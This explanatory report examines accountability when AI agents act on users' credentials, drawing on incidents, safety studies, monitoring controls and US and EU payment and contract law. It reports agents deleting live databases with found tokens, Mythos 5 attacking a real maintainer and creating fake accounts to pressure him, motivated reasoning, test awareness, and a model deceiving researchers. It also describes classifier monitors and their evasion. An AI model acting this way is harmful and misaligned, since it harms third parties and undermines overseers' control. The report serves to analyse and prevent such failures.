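Better proof of identity alone would not have prevented any of these incidents. Replit ran both the agent and the database, so it could have used ordinary software to block the changes Lemkin had forbidden, without needing information from another company. AWS received a command that the account's owner had mistakenly approved, and an accurate record of his approval would not have stopped it.

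The PocketOS incident was mainly a case of overly broad access and badly placed backups. If Railway had offered a token for domains only and PocketOS had used one, the deletion would have failed. But the accountability gap would have remained for a token properly created to delete volumes, because Railway couldn't have told whether the token's holder wanted to delete a test volume or the live one, or whether a person had approved the deletion.

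The accountability gap in the Medicare breach was clearest afterwards, when Services Australia learned that an OpenAI agent was responsible because OpenAI wrote to say so. The record of the agent's task was also on OpenAI's side, like the instruction not to buy in the shirt example. Signatures could have shortened the search for the agent's operator, but only if the agent had signed the requests it used to exploit the flaw and somebody had examined them.

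Identity would still help with prevention in one way. A provider could let Maria delete a live database herself but hold the same request from her agent until she confirms it.

### Controls on commands that nobody can undo

**Narrow, short-lived tokens.** Zhou and Zhang describe MiniScope, a system that can help keep an agent's access narrow by selecting permissions to fit its proposed plan. It also makes requests on the agent's behalf without revealing reusable credentials. MiniScope would not have been enough at PocketOS, where the agent found another token in a file. The company would also have had to keep stray credentials off any computer the agent could search.

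Short token lifetimes limit what a thief can do with a stolen token or an agent can do with a forgotten one. They protect much less against a mistake in the middle of a task, because the damage can be done before the token expires. For example, temporary AWS credentials last at least 15 minutes, whereas the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

With **delayed deletion**, the provider marks a resource as deleted and stops serving it, but keeps the data for a fixed period. AWS already requires a 7-to-30-day wait before deleting an encryption key, because losing the key makes everything encrypted with it unreadable. The delay has to apply to every way of deleting the resource, including old API endpoints, and the agent's credential must not allow the agent to shorten it.

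While a deletion is delayed, the customer pays for storage, and personal data remains after someone has asked for its removal. The delay also doesn't help if an agent changes a firewall rule or copies confidential files, since those actions take effect immediately. An agent that overwrites every row of a database hasn't formally deleted anything, so the delay doesn't apply and the company still needs earlier versions of the data.

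Backups need similar protection. If they are kept in a separate account, a token for the live system can't delete them. Neither PocketOS nor DataTalks.Club had a recent backup that it could access but the agent could not.

**Confirmation through a separate channel.** Many websites ask a person to type a resource's name before deleting it, which slows a person down, but an agent can type the name too. For a stronger check, the provider can send the request to a device or account that the agent can't use and wait for an answer. Microsoft's Azure offers a version of this for backups, where an administrator needs permission controlled by someone else before weakening a backup's protection.

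The message also has to state the consequences. Grigorev could have stopped his agent, but he believed that the command would remove only duplicates. "Run terraform destroy?" would have given him little information. He would have been much more likely to notice the mistake if the message had named the live database, given its size and warned that its backups would be deleted too. Software has to work out those details from the provider's records, because the agent's summary may contain the same misunderstanding.

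**Separating test and live systems.** If a company puts its test and live systems in different cloud accounts, a token for the test account gives no access to the live one. The agent can then delete and rebuild freely in the test account. A person or a tightly limited program moves finished changes to the live system. The separation fails if a credential for the live account has been left in the test environment, as happened at PocketOS.

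Any of these controls can fail if the agent is able to turn it off. Deletion protection on an AWS database, for example, blocks the deletion command, but anyone with permission to change the database's settings can disable it first. An agent with broad access might treat the refusal as an error to fix and do the same. Permission to remove a safeguard should therefore belong to a different identity from the one the agent uses.

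### Guidance for critical infrastructure

A wrong command to a power grid or water plant can injure people, a more serious harm than the business interruption a deleted database can cause. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from several other countries issued principles for AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. The agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions in these systems. They also favor sending data out of the control network for analysis, so that the AI system doesn't need permanent access to the network, and they want operators to be able to fall back on manual control.

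CISA, its Australian counterpart and other partners followed this in 2026 with guidance on agents in general. They recommend starting with low-risk tasks, avoiding broad access, and putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. For government systems, PM&C recommends using less old technology, connecting fewer systems to the internet and moving data into secure central environments. That advice applies to the Medicare portal, which was meant to be public but ran on a server that also held non-public files.

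The NCCoE project on agent identity gives deploying code to live systems as an example of what agents now do, but its more detailed guidance is not yet finished.

The evidence for these controls comes mostly from experience with human errors and ordinary software. Delayed deletion would clearly have helped PocketOS, since Railway has now added it to the endpoint the agent used. Nobody has published reliable figures on how often agents damage live systems, or compared similar companies with and without each control. Engineers who receive many confirmation messages may start approving them by reflex.

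A lack of past incidents is weak evidence of safety. Zhou and Zhang argue that tests should examine both an agent's behaviour and "the unauthorized effects that remain enabled". From its creation, the PocketOS token could delete the live volume, but a test that examined only how agents had used the token would have found nothing wrong until April.

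## Why more capable models can widen the gap, and what can narrow it

More capable agents can widen the accountability gap because they can do more after a single approval, operate more kinds of system and find more ways around an obstacle. Their users may also check their work less and let them hand parts of the task to sub-agents. All of this can increase the number of actions that no person specifically approved. A shop that receives a valid token still learns little about what the user wanted, however capable the agent is. But better models may also stay within their instructions more often, so the overall effect depends on which change is larger.

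### Out-of-scope actions per approval

If an agent takes N actions after one approval, and each has a chance p of falling outside what the user wanted, the expected number of out-of-scope actions is N × p. The figures below are invented:

| | Weaker agent, short task | Stronger agent, long task |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per approval (N) | 10 | 1,000 |
| Chance that each is out of scope (p) | 1% | 0.1% |
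| Expected out-of-scope actions per approval | 0.1 | 1 |
| Expected out-of-scope actions per 1,000 actions | 10 | 1 |

The stronger agent is ten times more reliable per action, yet each approval leads to ten times as many out-of-scope actions. The stronger agent would produce fewer than the weaker one if the chance that an action is out of scope (p) fell by a larger factor than the number of actions per approval (N) rose. With 1,000 actions per approval, p would have to be below 0.01%.

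The stronger agent does better in the last row. A company with a fixed amount of work would see a tenth as many out-of-scope actions, although an investigator would learn less about any one of them from each approval. If the company then gave the agent more than ten times as much work, the total number of out-of-scope actions would rise too.

Expected loss also depends on how severe the out-of-scope actions are. If an out-of-scope action costs $100 on average in the short task and $5 in the long one, the expected loss per approval falls from $10 to $5. But if the stronger agent's rare mistakes include deleting a live database, the loss could be far higher than one would expect from their number.

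### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, skilled contractors do the work first, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

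*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published on 20 November 2026. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length would grow about tenfold in a year. Faisal adds that models still do worse than people on open-ended work that calls for judgement. Deciding whether an action fits what a user wanted often calls for judgement too.

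A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs or how many actions it takes. It depends heavily on the chosen success rate. For early 2026, METR put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success but only 1.5 hours for 80%, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

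Some long tasks also end in ways their designers didn't intend. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks of more than eight hours.

People give agents much shorter tasks in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions with its models, including the coding agent Claude Code. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then declined somewhat.

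The threshold rose steadily and did not jump when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic concludes that more capable models were not the only cause, and suggests that experienced users came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious work.

### Systems built for people

An agent that can operate a screen can use almost any website or program, including those whose owners never planned for agents or set limits on what they may do. These systems usually can't distinguish the agent from the account holder, as with Fowler's grocery order.

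Agents are getting better and faster at using computers. On the OSWorld 2.0 test, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Turn length is therefore a poor substitute for N, since a faster agent may take just as many actions in half the time.

These scores measure what agents can operate, not what people use them for. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's API, software engineering accounted for almost half, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Anthropic had collected this data by early 2026, when agents were only beginning to spread into areas such as finance and online shopping.

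### Less scrutiny from users

New Claude Code users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

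Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic figure, quoted by Resilient Cyber, was 93%. Most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test how carefully people read the requests, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

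Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and those who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to approve them from the start. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it used the results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. Even so, the study is direct evidence that people can be recorded as approving a command they would probably have rejected if they had read it properly.

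Claude Code users pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. They reject 39% of the plans presented for their approval, compared with 3% of the requests. A plan describes what the agent is about to do as a whole, while a request may show only one technical command.

### More sub-agents

If a user's agent divides a task among ten sub-agents and each takes 100 actions, the user's single approval again covers 1,000 actions. The value of p may also rise, because an instruction can be lost when one agent briefs another, or because each agent leaves a problem to the others.

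There is less evidence for this cause. Anthropic says that many of the most sophisticated agents used a single conversation in 2025, whereas some systems now run several agents for hours. It gives no figures for the number of sub-agents and can't reliably tell which API requests belong to the same piece of work. A shop that receives an order from one of these agents has even less information than Anthropic.

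### The fake accounts in the AISI test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether agents could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The agents had internet access, and AISI had switched off some safety filters. It ran the challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine such runs out of 43 with its model Claude Mythos 5.

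In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the challenge. It then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and AISI (2026) reports no real-world harm.

The maintainer saw what looked like several people and couldn't tell that one agent, run by a government institute, controlled the accounts. Mythos 5 hadn't borrowed anyone's credential, so there was no principal's account to trace. AISI discovered the activity because its security team noticed unusual data leaving its own systems. The maintainer could still protect the project by judging the code, regardless of who sent it.

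Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the run with simulated tools to learn why the model had continued. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers edited Mythos 5's summary to include as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model resume the task and separately asked it about the situation.

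After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. Adding a section that told it not to attack cut this to 3 of 25 samples, so the ban helped a lot but was not a dependable control. Users would normally put such a ban in their own instructions, where it might have more effect than in a summary.

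The replays also show that an agent's reasoning can be unreliable evidence. Mythos 5's reasoning often justified the attack on the grounds that the maintainer was simulated. In one example, the basis for this was a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which a human developer could just as easily have written. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and warn that it can mislead the software that monitors agents. It could also mislead an investigator who relied on the provider's log, which would contain a plausible but false explanation.

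### Whether newer models respect limits better

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Each scenario specified a permitted target and told the model that earlier attempts had failed. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party:

| Anthropic model | Rate | OpenAI model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
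| Mythos 5 | 60% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | | |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | | |

The OpenAI rates rise with each model. The Anthropic rates rise sharply from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 but are close to zero for the newer models. Capability alone therefore doesn't determine these rates, and a developer may be able to reduce this behaviour without making a model less capable.

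When Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack, they mostly cited practical barriers, such as being unable to create an account. The other five models mainly reasoned that the attack was harmful or outside the task. This suggests that capability can matter, because a more capable model with the same attitude as the first three would overcome more of the practical barriers.

Some of the improvement may come from models recognising that they are being tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models considered this much more often, and they might behave worse when they don't suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Unlike the newer Anthropic models, it might have been more careful if it had believed that its actions were real.

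OpenAI's own test ranks two of the same models in the opposite order from AISI's scenarios, where GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. The test checks whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the released product's safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI based the test on an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and may have trained GPT-6 Astra to avoid that kind of failure. Even if it didn't, a perfect score on one test doesn't establish that a model will respect limits elsewhere.

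OpenAI confirmed in September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026). In internal tests, the model tried to deceive researchers and to act beyond its assigned tasks, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI had expected it to do more complex work with less human help, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026).

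These reports give no failure rate, so they can't show that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than the models in AISI's table. But they suggest that a model that works more independently won't necessarily be better at respecting limits. The tests also worked as a safeguard, since OpenAI withheld the model before customers could give it their credentials.

Severe incidents appear to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, separate from AISI's, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests where Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. Most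 of these transcripts came from Anthropic's own testing and training, so they don't show how often such incidents occur with customers' agents.

### The case that better models will narrow the gap

The replays and the AISI table also support an optimistic reading. Anthropic's newer models almost never attempted the attack, and recent models resist prompt injection better. If p falls quickly enough, users can approve longer tasks and still see fewer out-of-scope actions. A better model may also need fewer actions for the same task, which lowers N.

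Capable agents can also ask for help. Claude Code stops to ask questions at least twice as often on very complex tasks as on simple ones, and more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic found that 12% of its stops were to request missing credentials or access and 11% were to get approval before acting. An agent that asks for a credential, instead of searching for one as the PocketOS agent did, gives its principal a chance to refuse. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moment.

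Better models can also check other agents' work. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate AI classifier reviews each action before it runs. It blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, and Claude then looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions manually again.

The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers, and its performance did not decline in longer sessions. If it caught the same share of out-of-scope actions in the invented example, the long task would leave 0.11 out-of-scope actions per approval instead of 1, almost the same as the short task without a check. But real out-of-scope actions may be harder to recognise than the commands in the experiment, because many would be harmless if the user had asked for them.

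Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. An AI model also graded the harm.

One of Anthropic's internal examples shows how the check can enforce a limit that a credential does not. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The classifier compared the request with the role and blocked the action. The cloud provider could not have made that comparison because it did not have the original request.

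Attackers can still get past the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems.

Meanwhile, signed requests, tokens that name the agent, and payment mandates are improving verification. None of these requires a better model, though a better model could help draft precise limits for a user to approve.

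### Combining automated checks with better evidence

Auto mode reduces harmful actions but gives the receiving system no new information. A cloud provider, for example, can't tell whether a classifier reviewed a command. People also specifically approve fewer of the agent's actions. The accountability gap can therefore widen even as the agent becomes safer to use.

The rejection rate was 39% for plans and 3% for individual requests, which suggests that human approval works better at the planning stage. A user could review a plan, and each request could then carry signed limits based on it, as in Luitel's design. The agent would need further approval only if it had to depart from the plan.

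Dividing the work into stages would help only if someone examined each stage. Splitting a 1,000-action task into ten approvals lowers the expected number of out-of-scope actions per approval from 1 to 0.1, but the expected total is still 1 unless a reviewer or a technical limit blocks such actions. Limits matter most for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the tool calls in its API sample were irreversible. At that rate, a 1,000-action task would include about eight irreversible actions.

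### Capability or wider deployment

The five causes have different kinds of evidence behind them:

| Cause | What studies measure | What is still inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | Task difficulty and the length of agents' turns | The number of out-of-scope actions per approval |
| Computer use | Success on computer tasks | How often agents use systems never built for them |
| Unplanned routes | Behaviour in simulations and a few real incidents | The rate in ordinary use |
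| Less scrutiny | Automatic approval, and how often testers miss a dangerous command | Whether shoppers behave like software developers |
| More sub-agents | Performance of agent teams in experiments | How many sub-agents typical tasks use, and what receiving systems can trace |

The decline in scrutiny has the strongest direct evidence, and it can happen even if the model doesn't change. A company that keeps the same agent but stops reviewing its actions will have less evidence of who approved them.

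Wider deployment probably explains more of the growth in hard-to-trace requests so far. If A is the number of approvals, the expected number of out-of-scope actions is A × N × p. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. If each user gave it the same amount of work, p would have had to halve in those weeks to keep the total constant. The share of GitHub projects that show coding-agent activity has also more than doubled since late 2025, according to Anthropic.

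Capability probably matters more for how serious an incident can become. A weak agent with a broad token can delete a database, but it is less likely than a capable one to create several accounts and use them to pressure a stranger. People also give longer tasks and wider access to agents that succeed, which makes the effects of capability and wider deployment hard to separate. The available data on users comes mostly from one company's coding product.

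## Who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions

*Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) gives an invented example of a loss that existing payment systems can't detect. A user gives an agent $5,000 to plan a family holiday. The agent picks the wrong weekend for flights that can't be refunded, and the hotel it books is a 40-minute trip from the beach. The airline also uses an AI agent, which makes a revised offer that no longer includes checked bags, without pointing this out, and the user's agent accepts it. The user authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

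Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who also runs an AI company, lists five parties who could bear the loss. The table adds the reply that each would probably make:

| Party | Reason to make them pay | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| User | Gave an ambiguous instruction | The agent should have asked |
| Agent's provider | Its model misread the instruction | The user could have set stricter limits |
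| Merchant | Its own agent obtained worse terms for the user | It delivered what the order described |
| Platform that ranked the options | It steered the agent to a poor choice | The agent made the choice |
| Payment provider | It carried out the payment | The payment was within the user's limits |

According to Wagman, no current rule determines who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions. Payment law and contract law each cover part of the question, but lawmakers wrote most of these rules for people who lend someone a card or for programs that follow fixed steps.

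### Three disputed payments under US law

In the United States, a bank customer's protection depends largely on whether a payment was "unauthorized". Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from bank accounts, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. A customer who gives proper notice typically loses at most $50 on a credit card and $500 on a debit card, according to *The Next AI Frontier*, an analysis by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The card networks' "zero liability" rules often reduce these losses to zero.

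Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorized if

- someone other than the consumer initiated it,
- that person had no actual authority to do so, and
- the consumer received no benefit from it.

An exception covers people to whom the consumer gave a card, code or other means of access. Their transfers count as authorized until the consumer tells the bank otherwise. The official commentary applies this even when the person exceeds their authority. If a man lends his sister his debit card to buy a $30 shirt and she spends $300, he bears the whole loss. But transfers by a thief who obtained the card through robbery or fraud remain unauthorized.

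Regulation Z uses a similar test for credit cards, but its definition of unauthorized use also excludes use by anyone with "apparent" authority. A person has apparent authority if the cardholder's conduct gives others good reason to believe the cardholder approved the use.

| Case | How the rules apply | Who probably bears the loss at first |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies card details from an agent's settings and buys a laptop | The thief had no authority, and the user got no benefit | The bank, apart from any small amount the user owes |
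| Hidden text on a web page makes the agent send $200 to an attacker | The user gave access to the agent but not to the attacker | Unclear |
| The agent misreads a request and buys a $45 shirt instead of one under $30 | The user gave the agent access and received a shirt | The user |

The rule's wording is clearest for the stolen credential. For the injected instruction, it fits two opposing arguments. The bank could argue that the user gave the agent access and that the agent exceeded its authority, just as the sister did. The user could reply that the attacker actually initiated the transfer, and had obtained access by deceiving the agent.

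The exception also refers to "a person", and software is not a person. One solution is to treat the agent as a tool, so that the user counts as having initiated the payment. Another is to treat the agent's provider as the person who received access. Either way, the user would probably pay for the misread request. But Regulation E defines a means of access as one that the consumer can use, and some new payment credentials work only for an agent. A user with such a credential could therefore argue that they never gave anyone a means of access.

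If a disputed transfer goes to court, the bank has to prove that the transfer was authorized, which is difficult if it has a record of the charge but not of the instruction. Users can end an agent's authority by notifying the bank, but the bank can act on the notice only if it can tell the agent's payments from the user's own.

### What a chargeback can recover

When a bank refunds a cardholder, it doesn't necessarily absorb the loss. A chargeback is a process under the card networks' rules for taking the money back from the merchant:

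1. The cardholder disputes the payment, and the bank that issued the card credits the account.
2. The issuer sends the dispute through the card network to the merchant's bank, which passes it to the merchant.
3. The merchant loses the money unless it can show that the cardholder authorised the payment and that someone checked their identity.

Davis Wright Tremaine asks how a merchant could show this when an agent made the payment. An AP2 mandate might serve as evidence. The firm expects merchants to block agents with their existing fraud tools if there is no accepted form of proof.

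The networks also allow disputes over goods that never arrive or don't match their description. Neither ground applies to the holiday, because the hotel and the airline supplied what they advertised. Wagman notes that OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Wallet leave delivery and returns to merchants and preserve existing card protections. But those protections don't settle who pays for an agent's bad judgement.

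Chargebacks also move losses only among banks and merchants. The agent's provider is often outside this system, even if its model caused the problem. A shop that lost a chargeback over the misread shirt order would have to bring a separate legal claim to recover anything from the provider.

### Whether the user has to honour the contract

Even if a bank refunds a payment, the airline may still claim that the user owes it for the tickets. In the United States, the starting point is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted. It uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under the Act, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did.

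The holiday bookings therefore aren't invalid just because software made them. But UETA attributes an electronic record to someone only if it was "the act of the person", and it doesn't explain how to apply this to a program that doesn't follow its instructions. Its drafters expected that AI might one day act autonomously and left courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent".

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine suggests applying one test from agency law, which governs people who act for others, by asking whether the software stayed within its actual authority. A user may grant that authority expressly, as in "two tickets, up to $400 each", or leave the agent some discretion, as in "my regular grocery order". The firm says courts have not yet applied agency law to autonomous AI systems.

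The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of the law, takes the other approach. It treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", not as agents. If a program malfunctions in a way nobody expected, its user faces the same consequences as with any other faulty tool.

A human travel agent who books the wrong weekend can owe the customer compensation. If an AI agent makes the same mistake, it has no money to pay with, so the user would have to claim against its provider, whose terms may limit the compensation.

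UETA lets people undo some mistaken transactions. If someone types 11 instead of 1 on a website that gives them no chance to correct it, they can cancel the order by acting promptly and returning the goods. This rule covers a person's own error in dealing with someone else's program, but it doesn't clearly cover an error by the person's AI agent.

Other legal systems also accept automated contracts, but some address surprising results more directly:

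- **UN model law.** The UN's trade law commission adopted a model law on automated contracting in 2024. It generally attributes a system's actions to the person using it. An optional rule would stop the other side from relying on an action that this person couldn't reasonably have expected, if the other side knew or should have known that. The rule might help with a ticket at 50 times the normal price. It wouldn't help with the wrong weekend, which looks normal to an airline.
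- **Singapore case law.** In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange had led to automatic trades at about 250 times the market price. Singapore's highest court held that the exchange could not reverse them. To decide whether the trader that profited had known of the mistake, the judges examined what the programmer of its software knew. That works for a program with fixed rules, but the developer of an AI agent may have no idea what it will offer or accept.
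- **EU consumer law.** Shoppers can generally return online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. An EU customer could send back the shirt no matter who made the mistake. The right doesn't cover flights or hotel bookings for particular dates, so it wouldn't rescue the holiday.

### EU payment rules when the user is absent

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires strong customer authentication for most online payments. The payer must supply at least two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. Their approval must also specify one amount and one payee, which is hard to do if an agent will choose the shop and price after the payer approves.

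| Way to pay | What the user does | Why it fits agents poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each payment | Confirms the amount and payee on a phone | The user isn't really absent |
| Let a merchant charge later | Authenticates once, when agreeing to future charges | The user has to choose the merchant in advance |
| Use an exemption | Makes small payments, or pays merchants on a trusted list | Small payments stop at €30 each, with a limit on how many can follow one another |

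The shirt might qualify as a small payment, but the flights would not. Banks also have a reason to be cautious with exemptions, because the customer normally owes nothing if the bank doesn't require strong authentication and the payment turns out to be unauthorised.

PSD2 lets customers ask for a refund of a payment they authorised if they agreed to it without knowing the exact amount and it exceeds what they could reasonably have expected. They must ask within eight weeks. This could help someone whose agent agreed to an open-ended hotel bill, but not someone whose only complaint is that the agent chose an unsuitable hotel.

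The EU is replacing PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation and a third directive. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on both in November 2025. Companies get more than a year to adapt after formal adoption, so PSD2 still governs payments in December 2026. The European Commission's original proposal would keep strong authentication and ban most "screen scraping", in which outside software reads a customer's bank account through the bank's ordinary website. An agent that operates a user's online banking in a browser could fall under that ban.

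The UK's Financial Conduct Authority said in March 2026 that it would consider whether its rules need to change for payments that agents start.

### When the user approves but the shop objects

In Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, the users have no complaint, but the shop doesn't want their agent. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site, according to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*

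Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for not disclosing when its AI tool, Comet, was shopping on a person's behalf, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). In that case the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a site may revoke an outside company's access even if users shared their passwords with it. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) says that no court had previously applied this rule to AI agents. Perplexity argued that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The trial court sided with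 Amazon in March 2026 and temporarily barred Comet's assistant from the store.

The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August. Its central reasoning was that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Since the user had accessed Amazon with that tool, Perplexity itself probably had not. The judges also worried that Amazon's argument could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to rule on agents under the CFAA, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

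Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continues in the trial court.

A user's permission was therefore enough to defeat Amazon's hacking claims at this early stage, though it may not protect against a contract claim. The court limited its decision to "access" under the hacking laws and to the evidence before it. According to a footnote quoted in McCarthy's post, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

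Amazon is now relying on those terms. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and the next day it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Both moves rest on contract law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Users who sent Muse to shop saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

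Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at launch that passwords and payment methods stay in secure storage, where Muse can't see them. Meta declined Amazon's request to remove the store from Muse.

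Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's post, asks what the ruling means for users, since if they accessed the site and Perplexity didn't, Amazon might pursue them instead. He argues that sites need some way to keep out hostile visitors, but that strictly enforcing their terms could expose people to serious legal claims for ordinary browsing.

If courts applied the same reasoning to payment and contract disputes and treated agents as tools, the user would be responsible for the shirt and the holiday. The Ninth Circuit did not extend its reasoning to those disputes, and it left open whether Perplexity could be liable for its assistant's actions under other laws, including tort law. Goldman also expects courts to examine how much a provider does to help its users. A provider that does enough could become legally responsible, but nobody has yet defined how much is enough.

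### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

A bill from US Senator Mark Warner would limit large platforms' power to refuse agents access. Warner published a discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July. The draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would let users of platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop, manage accounts and post content "on the same terms as a user".

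The user's authorisation would have to be documented, limited in scope and revocable. Providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and platforms could refuse agents whose providers had not registered or that repeatedly enabled fraud. Under the draft, an agent must

- follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations,
- not benefit itself at the user's expense,
- act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person,
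- keep real-time records and show them to the user on request, and
- not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission.

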